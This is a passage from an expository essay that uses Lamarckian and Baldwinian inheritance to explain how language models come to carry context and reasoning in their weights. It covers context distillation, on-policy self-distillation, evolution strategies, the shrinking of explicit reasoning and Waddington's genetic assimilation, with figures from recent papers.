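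Here $p_0$ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $X$ is text from a large general collection. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single token it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

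Context distillation trains a model to respond as if the prompt were already in its context. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would be simpler, but it would instead make the model assign a higher probability to text like the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not start out predicting 64, although it soon picks up the pattern if someone begins counting.

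The distilled assistant did about as well as the prompted one on many tests. People who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, so distillation probably lost a little of the prompt's effect.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to worked reasoning. They first used 500 worked sums to teach a small model to add on a scratchpad. It got 93% of eight-digit sums right with the scratchpad and 0% without it. They then had the model solve many more sums on the scratchpad and trained it to give only the final answers. Its accuracy without the scratchpad rose to 95%. They compare this with typing a friend's phone number, which takes conscious effort at first and later becomes a habit.

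Unlike STaR, which trains a model to write out its reasoning, this procedure trains it to answer without doing so. There are about 8 million billion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so the model can't have just memorised the totals. It must have inherited some way of adding that doesn't require writing out the steps.

Snell and colleagues also compared context distillation with ordinary fine-tuning for turning English questions into database queries, using eight solved examples for each database. Fine-tuning on the examples gave 18.9% accuracy. Context distillation, which trained the model to behave as it did with the examples in its context, gave 27.9%, close to the 28.2% it reached when the examples were in its context.

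### Scoring the student's own answers

The version of the model that has the context is usually called the *teacher*, and the version without it is called the *student*. In the original method, the student trains on text it did not write. When it later writes an answer alone, an early mistake can leave it partway through an answer unlike anything in its training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result that, in the worst case, the total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length.

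Newer methods therefore train the student on its own answers, which researchers call *on-policy* training:

1. The student gets a question without the context and writes an answer.
2. The teacher gets the question, the context and the student's answer. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

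Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, write the objective as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_t \,\|\, T_t)\right]$$

$$S_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad T_t = \pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the question and $c$ is the context.
- $y$ is the answer that the student writes without the context, and $n$ is its length in tokens.
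- $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's.
- $S_t$ and $T_t$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible token at position $t$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and the student's answers.

The order of the two distributions inside the divergence affects how much the student learns about words it rarely writes. Suppose the student gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the teacher gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. A gradient step of size 1 raises the logit of the third word by 0.21 with the student first, as above, and by 0.75 with the teacher first. The student-first step is smaller because that form gives little weight to words the student rarely writes. The teacher-first update is the same as the one in expert iteration, with the teacher's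 probabilities in place of the search's. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derived their method with the student first but got the best results with the teacher first.

If the teacher's weights change in step with the student's, errors can feed back on themselves. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Ye and colleagues reached 53.9% with a fixed teacher and 18.8% with one that changed along with the student. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use a slow-moving average of the student's weights as the teacher.

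### New facts and skills

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this method can add facts to a model. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended, so the model could answer none of the questions before training. During training, the teacher saw the relevant article and a worked answer. The table gives the share of answers with every detail correct and the accuracy on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

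| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |

When the teacher was given only the article, the 89% fell to 75%. This is probably because an article contains many details irrelevant to the question, and the worked answer indicates which details matter. The student is never given the article, so it can learn only what is reflected in the teacher's probabilities.

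The method also worked for skills. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with a demonstration in its context. The researchers read 50 of its chains of thought and found valid reasoning in every one, so the model wasn't just copying the demonstrations. In the skill-learning tests, the trained student kept its advantage over the original model even when both had 128 attempts per problem. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts. When one model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning eroded them.

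The benefit of self-distillation depends on how well the model already uses a context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 7 points better for one with 14 billion. In biological terms, the method can pass on only what the model's plasticity already allows. It can also pass on side effects of the context, such as answers that begin "Based on the text" when there is no text.

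### Lessons from the model's own attempts

Ye and colleagues tested material that the model produced itself, whereas the useful material in those experiments came from outside the model. The model attempted 30 problems and wrote down general lessons after each one. For mathematics, it wasn't told which of its answers were right. One lesson was that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating cycles, which is the method in the powers of 7 example. The researchers then trained the lessons' effect into the weights. They did the same with Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the player has to avoid holes and work out some of the rules by playing.

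| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 20.2% | 26.5% |

The trained models did better than the same models with the lessons in their context. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the additional problems the student practised on during training.

The model first had to extract the lessons from its earlier attempts. On a separate set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 75.1% with nothing added to the context, 77.4% with the lessons added, and 70.5% with the full attempts added instead. The full attempts contain everything in the lessons, but also much that applies only to the old problems. Training the model to behave as it did with the full attempts in context would have trained the worse performance into the weights.

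### A rule the model could recite but not use

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, compared two ways of writing the same discovery into the weights. The discovery was a hidden rule about sets of three whole numbers, such as that the numbers rise from left to right. A program used the model to narrow down 24 candidate rules by asking whether particular sets fitted. With an 8-billion-weight model, the program found the right rule in 80% of games, after about ten questions.

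The first method trained the model 20 times on the sentence stating the rule. The second had the model judge new sets of numbers with the rule in its context, then trained it to give the same judgements without the rule. Both methods changed the same weights by similar amounts.

Saka then tested whether the model could tell new sets that fit the rule from those that didn't. The score is the chance that the model rates a random set that fits above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

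| What training wrote in | Score after training | Score with the rule in context |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence stating the rule | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Judgements made with the rule | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The model trained on the sentence could recite it perfectly but sorted no better than chance, while the model trained on judgements sorted almost as well as it would have with the rule in its context. In a larger test, with 100 games and a gentler form of training, the model trained on judgements scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule in context.

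The Lamarckian test explains the difference. With the rule in context, the model acquires the trait of sorting sets of numbers correctly. Training on the sentence that states the rule makes that sentence more probable, which is a different trait, so the direction condition fails. A description of the behaviour is therefore a poor answer to Hinton and Nowlan's question of what to write, while examples of the behaviour give backpropagation the right target.

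An acquired trait can therefore be inherited if it changes what the model does on inputs that training can include, but a statement the model has merely read or written may be inherited only as a statement. Askell and colleagues' counting example and the 9% that Shenfeld and colleagues got from training on articles alone are both consistent with this.

In Saka's comparison, the training on statements repeated one sentence, while the judgements covered many different sets of numbers, so the variety of the training material may explain part of the gap. Many different documents that explain and apply a rule could work much better than one sentence, so the comparison doesn't show that training on statements always fails.

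The sentence method also did more damage. In a separate test, Saka wrote 30 facts into a smaller model in the same way, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of the loss came from answers that no longer followed the required format, but some came from worse reasoning. Writing a rule into the larger model as judgements changed its corresponding score by at most 1.5 points.

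### The solution or the manner of solving

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student whose teacher sees the solution to its problem is learning from that solution. They instead gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was neither a solution to the student's problem nor a hint. In nearly every comparison, the student did at least as well as when the teacher saw the solution to the student's own problem.

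They then varied the example for a model with 4 billion weights. The scores are from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's score |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% |
| The solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| That solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
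| Only the answer to the same problem | 18.7% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A worked solution of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |

Each trained score comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The large ones suggest that the student inherited mainly the way of working that the teacher uses when given a substantial piece of mathematics. The error in the example hardly mattered because the student wasn't learning the example's conclusion. But the way of working has to suit the task, since training made the student worse when the teacher was given physics solutions or the trivial sum.

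Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, reached a similar conclusion by replacing solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of about 18 to 39 tokens. The hints named a strategy, a way of framing the problem or just its category. For models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the best hints beat the full solutions by about 1.5 points. Showing the teacher only the answer did about as well as the full solution, which seems to contradict the 18.7% in the table. However, both teacher and student were in the ordinary mode in the table, whereas here only the teacher was in the model's "thinking" mode, meant for longer reasoning. Ichihara and colleagues found that this difference between teacher and student can by itself improve the student, even if the teacher sees nothing extra.

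A model can learn a useful way of reasoning even from chains of thought that end in the wrong answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained a model on such chains, then tested it on the same problems. Its score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, whereas memorising the wrong answers should have made it collapse. A model trained on correct chains scored 36.4%.

These results are compatible with the experiment on natural disasters. A model cannot work out by reasoning which regions a 2025 earthquake affected, so in that experiment it had to learn the facts in the context. A model that trains on competition problems already knows most of the mathematics and has more to gain from a better way of using it. What the student inherits from a context therefore depends partly on what it lacked, so a person who reads the context can be wrong about what the student will learn from it.

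### When a person wrote the context

The assistant trained by Askell and colleagues is a hard case for the Lamarckian reading. The model acts as an assistant after reading a prompt, which satisfies the acquisition condition. Training targets that behaviour, each update moves the model towards it, and the behaviour remains when the prompt is removed. The case therefore meets all four conditions for Lamarckian inheritance.

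But the researchers, not the model, decided that politeness and accuracy are useful, and they wrote the conversations. The model acquired its habits from instruction, unlike Lamarck's giraffe, which stretched because it needed the leaves.

In the earlier example, a mother teaches her daughter Latin. Context distillation is like the daughter's children being born speaking it, so that a piece of culture becomes an instinct. The Baldwin effect could produce something similar in animals over many generations, whereas context distillation does it by copying, in one round of training.

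The trait is best described as having a cultural origin and a Lamarckian route into the weights. The four conditions concern only the route, not who first had the idea. This makes sense because the same prompt could lead to the same weight update whether a person or the model wrote it.

A trait's origin still affects what the model can gain. A taught trait can contain information that the model could never have worked out, such as the facts about the 2025 disasters, but the model can only discover and pass on traits within reach of its own search.

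Many cases are mixed. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein gave a model general advice during training, such as to look for symmetry in a problem. The model made eight attempts at each problem, five each with a different piece of advice and three with none. The researchers then trained the model to imitate only the correct attempts, without showing it the advice. They supplied the advice, but the model inherited only those of its effects that appeared in correct attempts. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, first-attempt scores were 5% higher than with standard reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion weights gained nothing, apparently because the advice did not help it solve problems it could not solve before.

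| Work | What the student learned to do without | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Conversations with a helpful assistant | People |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Demonstrations, or articles with answers | Existing datasets, Wikipedia and other models |
| Dilkes and colleagues | Advice on strategy | Stronger models |
| Snell and colleagues, on addition | Working on a scratchpad | The model, using a method it had been taught |
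| Saka | A rule about numbers | The model's answers, which narrowed down 24 supplied rules |
| Ye and colleagues, on lessons | General lessons | The model's own attempts |

Even when people choose which trait to teach, the result depends partly on how the model interprets their examples. None of the fourteen conversations showed an assistant refusing to help with something harmful, yet the prompt also improved the model's scores on avoiding harm. The model had extended the examples to cases they did not cover. Context distillation trains this interpretation into the weights along with what people wrote, so they don't fully control what the model inherits.

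### Leaving some lessons in the prompt

Lessons can also stay in the prompt while training changes the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving a set of prompts and training the model. A program tests the prompts on the current model, rewrites them using another model's criticism, and keeps four or eight that work well on different problems. The model then goes through six steps of reinforcement learning with those prompts in the context, after which the program revises the prompts again for the changed model.

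On three tasks (mathematics, fact-checking and predicting the output of computer code), this method matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning with a third to about 70% as many training steps, then surpassed it. At equal scores, the model's policy was also up to 70% closer to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. One explanation is that the prompts contained the advice specific to each task, so the weights did not have to encode it.

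The smaller change left the model better able to learn something new. Tiwari and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and trained them on fact-checking with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model whose mathematics training had used only reinforcement learning fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained with evolving prompts ended up close to one with no earlier mathematics training.

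This method has no step that trains the prompts' effect into the weights. The prompts are always in the context during reinforcement learning, so the model learns to use them, and nothing directly trains it to perform well without them. Like saved notes, the prompts resemble Baldwin's social heredity because they pass from one version of the model to the next as text.

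## Baldwinian training and the shrinking of explicit reasoning

The methods described so far all use gradient descent to make particular outputs more probable, whether a search program, a person or the model itself produced them. Baldwinian training instead updates the weights based only on how well each version of them performed, not on what the model worked out.

Training is Baldwinian in the strict sense if it meets three requirements:

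1. The training program tries several versions of the weights.
2. Each version learns or reasons about a task, and the program then discards whatever it learned or wrote.
3. The next weights depend only on the versions tried and their scores.

The model still acquires something during use, but the content condition of the Lamarckian test fails by design.

### Evolution strategies

A method called *evolution strategies* fits this definition. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it on language models with up to 8 billion weights. Each round has three steps:

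1. The program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. The copies answer a set of questions, and the program scores their answers.
3. The program moves the original weights towards the random changes in copies that scored above average, and away from those in copies that scored below average.

If $\varepsilon_i$ is the list of random changes in copy $i$ and $R_i$ is its score, the update is

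$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If three copies score 60, 62 and 64, their $Z$ values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The weights then move towards the third copy's changes and away from the first's.

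The random changes don't depend on anything a copy writes. A chain of thought may run to thousands of words, but it affects the update only through one number.

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO don't fit the strict definition, because they raise the probability of the successful text itself.

If the copies sample their answers, the expected update from evolution strategies follows almost the same gradient as reward-only training, averaged over models with slightly different weights. But the two methods get very different amounts of information from each trial. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the update into a useful part along the gradient and a random part at right angles to it. In a simplified model with $d$ weights and $N$ copies, the random part is about $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long as the useful part, or about 15,000 times as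 long for 7 billion weights and 30 copies. The update can still work because much of this movement hardly affects the task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small subset of the larger weight changes accounted for the gains.

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every method had the same number of training trials. PPO, in the table below, is another common reinforcement learning method.

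| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Reinforcing successful text works poorly for the smallest model. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 97% of groups of 30 attempts contain no success to reinforce. Evolution strategies can change the model directly and may produce a copy that succeeds more often.

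Copying successful text does better on some other tasks. Ba and colleagues trained models on two sets of mathematics problems, using equal computation for each method. GRPO improved first attempts more on average, but evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts. On the easier training set, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. This fits the idea that reinforcing particular solutions makes the alternatives less likely, while training on a score alone preserves more of them.

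Despite its name, the method can improve a model even when none of its offspring is better than the original. Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 800 small Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, some randomly changed copies beat the original. Later, all 30 copies were usually worse, yet the original kept improving. The random changes are nearly equal in size, so they do roughly equal damage. The remaining differences in score show which directions are better, and averaging over the copies cancels some of the noise. Taking a small step in the best copy's direction also helped, but less than using the average. The method therefore meets the strict definition of Baldwinian training even though no better copy has to survive.

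### Evolving a starting point for learning

When evolution strategies train a language model, each copy reasons within its context while its weights stay fixed. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, studied small networks whose weights changed during their lifetimes. Each network inherited starting weights, trained on a task by gradient descent and received a score. Its offspring inherited the starting weights with random mutations, and the program discarded the trained weights.

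In one task, each lifetime presented a different sine wave. A network trained on ten points from the wave for five gradient steps, then had to predict ten other points. No fixed network could fit every wave. After 20,000 generations of evolution, the best starting network produced a sine wave before any training, and five steps were enough to adjust it to the one it faced.

The team also trained a simulated cheetah to run, and compared this Baldwinian method with a Lamarckian one that passed on the trained weights. When the target speed rose slightly from one episode to the next, the Lamarckian method did better, because the weights that suited the last speed were a good start for the next. When the cheetah had to alternate between running forwards and backwards, the Lamarckian networks learned only to run backwards, while the Baldwinian ones could learn either direction afresh. Baldwinian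 inheritance also led to faster learning in this second task, with evolved learning rates of 0.005 to 0.01, compared with about 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance. The Baldwinian method did better here because no single running direction could suit every episode, though the comparison rests on only two runs of each method.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2025 study that the journal eLife published with reviews in 2026, used a similar procedure called evolutionary conditioning. In one task, networks learned facts such as that a canary can fly. Ordinary training took 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while training from weights that had evolved for 4,000 generations took 148. Yet the networks' performance hadn't improved during evolution, when each lifetime allowed only 100 passes.

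The reviewers disputed how new this was. One considered the algorithm a rediscovery, citing Hinton and Nowlan, Fernando and colleagues, and *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which uses gradient descent to find starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. The reviewer accepted the study's distinction between selecting weights before and after learning, but thought that earlier work had already drawn it. That wording can mislead, because both kinds of program score a network after it has learned. A Baldwinian program then copies the network's starting weights, while a Lamarckian one copies its trained weights.

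Another reviewer asked how much selection contributed, and proposed a comparison in which a network repeatedly trains briefly and then receives random noise. That comparison would be Lamarckian, since each round would build on the last round's training. Evolutionary conditioning discards the training, so its gains can't come from accumulated training steps. A version with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would test the contribution of selection more directly.

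MAML is a borderline case. It discards the trained weights, but it calculates how each starting weight affected the result of learning, so it updates the starting weights using derivatives as well as scores. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* describes another borderline case, in which a program tries random changes to a model's weights, selects the best copies, and then trains the original model on the reasoning those copies wrote. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way reached 92.9% on school word problems, compared with just under 89% for evolution strategies with the same computation.

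| Method | What the program varies | What determines the next weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's outputs | The text of the outputs, weighted by score |
| Evolution strategies | The weights | The scores of the random changes |
| Fernando and colleagues, Baldwinian version | The starting weights | Scores after learning |
| Fernando and colleagues, Lamarckian version | The starting weights | Scores and the trained weights |
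| MIT's combined method | The weights | Text written by the best copies |

Baldwinian inheritance alone doesn't make learned behaviour inborn. That usually requires a cost of learning, which Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models as the risk of dying young. If $L(\theta_n)$ is the log-probability of surviving step $n$ of childhood, an animal's log-probability of surviving all of it is

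$$\log F = \sum_n L(\theta_n)$$

Suppose one animal has a 50%, 90% and then 99% chance of surviving three successive dangers, and another has a 90%, 95% and then 99% chance. Both would score the same on a test of final skill, but their chances of reaching adulthood are 45% and 85%, so selection over the whole childhood favours the second animal, which needed to learn less.

### Waddington's fruit flies

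Waddington demonstrated genetic assimilation in fruit flies. In an experiment published in 1953, he heat-shocked developing flies, and about 40% grew wings without certain cross-veins. He bred from the flies that had reacted, heat-shocked their offspring, and repeated this for several generations. Eventually some flies lacked the veins without any heat shock. In a similar experiment, ether vapour made some embryos develop a second thorax, and after about 20 generations of selection some flies developed one without ether.

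In the usual explanation, the effects of many genes add up to a score, and a fly loses the veins if its score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is normally 10 but drops to 6 after a heat shock. If the first flies score between 4 and 8, only those above 6 lose the veins, and only after a heat shock. Breeding from them raises the scores of later generations until some exceed 10 and lose the veins without a heat shock. This explanation doesn't require changes in a fly's wing to affect its eggs or sperm.

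In 2017, Fanti and colleagues repeated the experiments with DNA sequencing and traced the wing changes to new mutations, including pieces of DNA that had moved because of the heat. The heat may therefore have created some of the variation as well as revealing it, though the mutations still needed selection to spread.

Assimilation can also happen without a penalty for learning, as in Waddington's experiment, where nothing penalised flies for needing heat. Selecting flies that reacted readily to heat eventually produced some that reacted without it. Training a model to reason well might similarly have the side effect of making it more likely to answer correctly even without reasoning.

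### Taking the reasoning away

The matching test for a model is to remove its reasoning and see whether the behaviour remains, comparing the result with its performance without reasoning before training. Suppose a model scores 40% without reasoning before training and 90% with reasoning afterwards. If the trained model scores 85% without reasoning, it no longer needs reasoning for most of what it gained. If it scores 45%, most of the gain still depends on reasoning. The model in the addition experiment by Snell and colleagues clearly passes this test, since it learned to add without its scratchpad.

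Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report that something similar happens during ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained several models with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE for 100 iterations, with 32 attempts per iteration. The tasks were school mathematics, everyday knowledge, and multiple-choice questions about code in Rust, OCaml and PHP. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

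Reasoning first became longer while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy then rose, and reasoning reached its greatest length. Finally, reasoning became shorter while accuracy stayed high. Singh and colleagues report that the trained models kept their performance with reasoning switched off. They compare this with a person who first has to think through a skill and later performs it automatically.

The evidence for the last step is thin. Singh and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for the models without reasoning, so the size of the change is unclear. They measured progress every 50 iterations, which allows only about three measurements in a run of 100. The curve they describe also pools different models and tasks. With the reasoning mode switched off, a model behaved like an ordinary language model, which may still write out steps in its answer.

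Two further results suggest that training changed more than the length of the models' reasoning. The share of reasoning that was both correct and complete fell as accuracy rose. However, chains that skipped steps counted as incomplete, so shorter reasoning could lower this share without being wrong. The models also got worse at the tasks they weren't training on once their reasoning began to shrink. This decline would fit a move from a flexible method to habits suited to one task, but it could also be ordinary forgetting.

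### Does anything favour shorter reasoning?

Singh and colleagues do not mention a length penalty. The second phase of the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours individuals that need to learn less, would therefore require some other pressure to reason less.

The training formula could explain the rise and fall in answer length that Singh and colleagues describe, even if no reasoning moved into the weights. GRPO normally divides the credit for an answer by its length, so it reinforces each token in a correct 100-token answer four times as strongly as each token in a correct 400-token answer. It also penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Samineni and colleagues found that answers became shorter on problems a model could solve and longer on those it couldn't. A model that fails often at first and succeeds often later could therefore write longer answers at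 first and shorter ones later. This explanation may not cover Singh and colleagues' runs with PPO and REINFORCE.

Long reasoning also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step solution 37% of the time. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training often shortens answers without an explicit penalty for length, while preserving or improving accuracy. However, the shortening is clearest early in training, when Singh and colleagues saw reasoning get longer.

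These pressures don't always shorten reasoning, even on problems that a model always solves. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers to such problems got longer, although GRPO gives no direct signal on them. The likely cause is that training on hard problems makes the model use more words associated with reasoning, and the same weights then produce those words on easy problems too.

Explicit penalties have a stronger effect. In *Leash* (2025), a length penalty reduced the average length of answers to competition mathematics problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% as answers got shorter, while checking, listing possibilities and setting subgoals remained about as common. The model may have become better at choosing the right path first, which would be partial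 assimilation, or it may have stopped exploring paths it didn't need. Removing the rest of the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

Such training usually penalizes reasoning while also directly reinforcing the text, so even a clear case of assimilation would not be strictly Baldwinian. Qiu and colleagues came closer to a strictly Baldwinian case when they trained models with evolution strategies and rewarded short answers. For the question "Name one primary color", the ideal answer was "Red". Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense unless a penalty kept them close to the original model, while those trained with evolution strategies did not, even without the penalty. But this experiment rewarded only brevity on simple questions, and did not test whether a model could stop reasoning about hard problems and still get them right.

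### Removing the steps on a schedule

Researchers can also remove the reasoning themselves. The method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) first trains a model on questions, worked steps and answers, then deletes more of the steps as training continues. If the schedule removes eight tokens in each pass through the data, a 40-token chain disappears after five passes. The program sometimes deletes a few extra tokens at random, so the model gets some practice with shorter chains before the next stage.

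This is like gradually lowering the temperature of Waddington's heat shock, except that gradient descent trains the model directly on the right answer at every stage. The result resembles genetic assimilation, but the method doesn't depend on selection among different weights.

Learning to reason explicitly can help a model learn to answer immediately when direct training fails. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained models to track a machine's changing state as it reads a list of symbols. Models trained only on the final state failed, while those that wrote every intermediate state succeeded. Gradually removing the intermediate states then taught models to give the final state directly. Even a single-layer model could do this.

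*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a model can learn to solve the parity problem without written steps while still needing fewer training examples, as it does with those steps. The problem is to determine whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. With $k$ bits, the usual schedule takes $k-1$ stages, so avoiding written steps when the model is in use requires a longer training process.

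The immediate skill may be less general. In the state-tracking experiment, models that wrote their steps did almost as well on unfamiliar kinds of input as on familiar ones, while models that had internalised the steps did much worse on the unfamiliar kinds. A model can therefore pass the removal test on ordinary questions even though it has lost flexibility.

Internalising can also be a matter of degree. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) first fine-tuned models on reasoning about long documents, then added only part of the resulting weight change to the original model:

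$$\theta = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$, the model wrote no visible reasoning but still benefited from the training. At $\alpha = 0.5$, visible reasoning returned and outputs were 12.4 times as long. The same weight change can favour either an immediate answer or written reasoning, depending on how much of it is applied.

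### When models learn in context and when in weights

Chains of thought are one form of plasticity, and learning from examples in the prompt (*in-context learning*) is another. In *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested when a small network similar to a language model relies on in-context learning and when it relies on answers stored in its weights.

In one task, the network saw images of handwritten characters with labels of 0 or 1, then had to label another example of one of those characters. It could copy the label from the prompt or remember it from earlier training. The researchers varied how often the labels in the prompt were right and how often the correct labels changed during training. They then tested the network with prompts whose labels came from a new, unrelated assignment. The score was

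$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{weights}} + E_{\text{context}}}$$

where $E_{\text{weights}}$ is the error measured against the labels from training and $E_{\text{context}}$ is the error against those in the prompt. A score of 1 means complete reliance on the prompt, and 0 means complete reliance on the weights.

The network tended to learn in context when labels changed and prompts were reliable, and to store the labels in its weights when they were nearly permanent, much as a stable environment favours instinct. However, when the prompts were always right, the network could keep relying on them even if the labels never changed. Using the prompts did not reduce its accuracy, so there was little pressure to memorise the labels.

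When labels were permanent and prompts were less reliable, the network typically relied on the prompt first and later shifted to its weights, a change Ku and colleagues compare with genetic assimilation. The order could reverse in a second task, predicting points on a sine wave. Ku and colleagues suggest that the network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. Consistent with this, when memorising was made easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, the network relied on its weights first and the prompt later.

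A shift from context to weights doesn't by itself show a Baldwin effect, because training supplies the correct label throughout, and the weights could learn the labels without help from the network's ability to use the prompt. Ku and colleagues suggest that early learning in context might speed up later learning in weights, but they didn't test this. The slides for the 2026 version of their work, *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, still list it as future research. Learning in context might also slow learning in weights. If the prompt already gives the right answer, the error is small and gradient descent does little to store the answer in the weights, much as strong learning can hide genetic differences from selection. An experiment could test this by training some networks with useful examples in their early prompts and others without them, then comparing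 how soon each group can answer from its weights alone.

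## How fast each kind of inheritance changes behaviour

Evolutionary algorithms allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of inheritance, since the same local search can run with its results either written back to the genome (Lamarckian) or discarded (Baldwinian). Lamarckian inheritance is often faster, as one would expect if offspring start where their parents left off, but on some problems it is slower by a huge factor.

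### Why writing back can get stuck

In 1994 Whitley, Gordon and Mathias found functions on which Lamarckian search stops at a *local optimum*, a solution better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall. Evolution without learning stopped there too, while Baldwinian search reached the best solution. Their mathematical model used strings of only four bits in an infinitely large population. Benito and colleagues have since proved how the gap grows on larger problems.

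Their test problem is a string of $n$ bits divided into blocks of length $k$. The goal is to make every bit a 1. If the first incomplete block is number $c$ and contains $u$ 1s, the score is

$$k(c-1) + (k-1-u)$$

Each complete block at the start earns $k$ points. The next block is a trap because it earns more points the fewer 1s it has, unless all its bits are 1, when it earns the full $k$ points. The table shows the third block of a long string with $k=4$ when the first two blocks are complete.

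| Third block | Score | Result of local search | Score after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 11 | 0000 | 11 |
| 1000 | 10 | 0000 | 11 |
| 1100 | 9 | 0000 | 11 |
| 1110 | 8 | 1111, then on to the next block | 15 or more |

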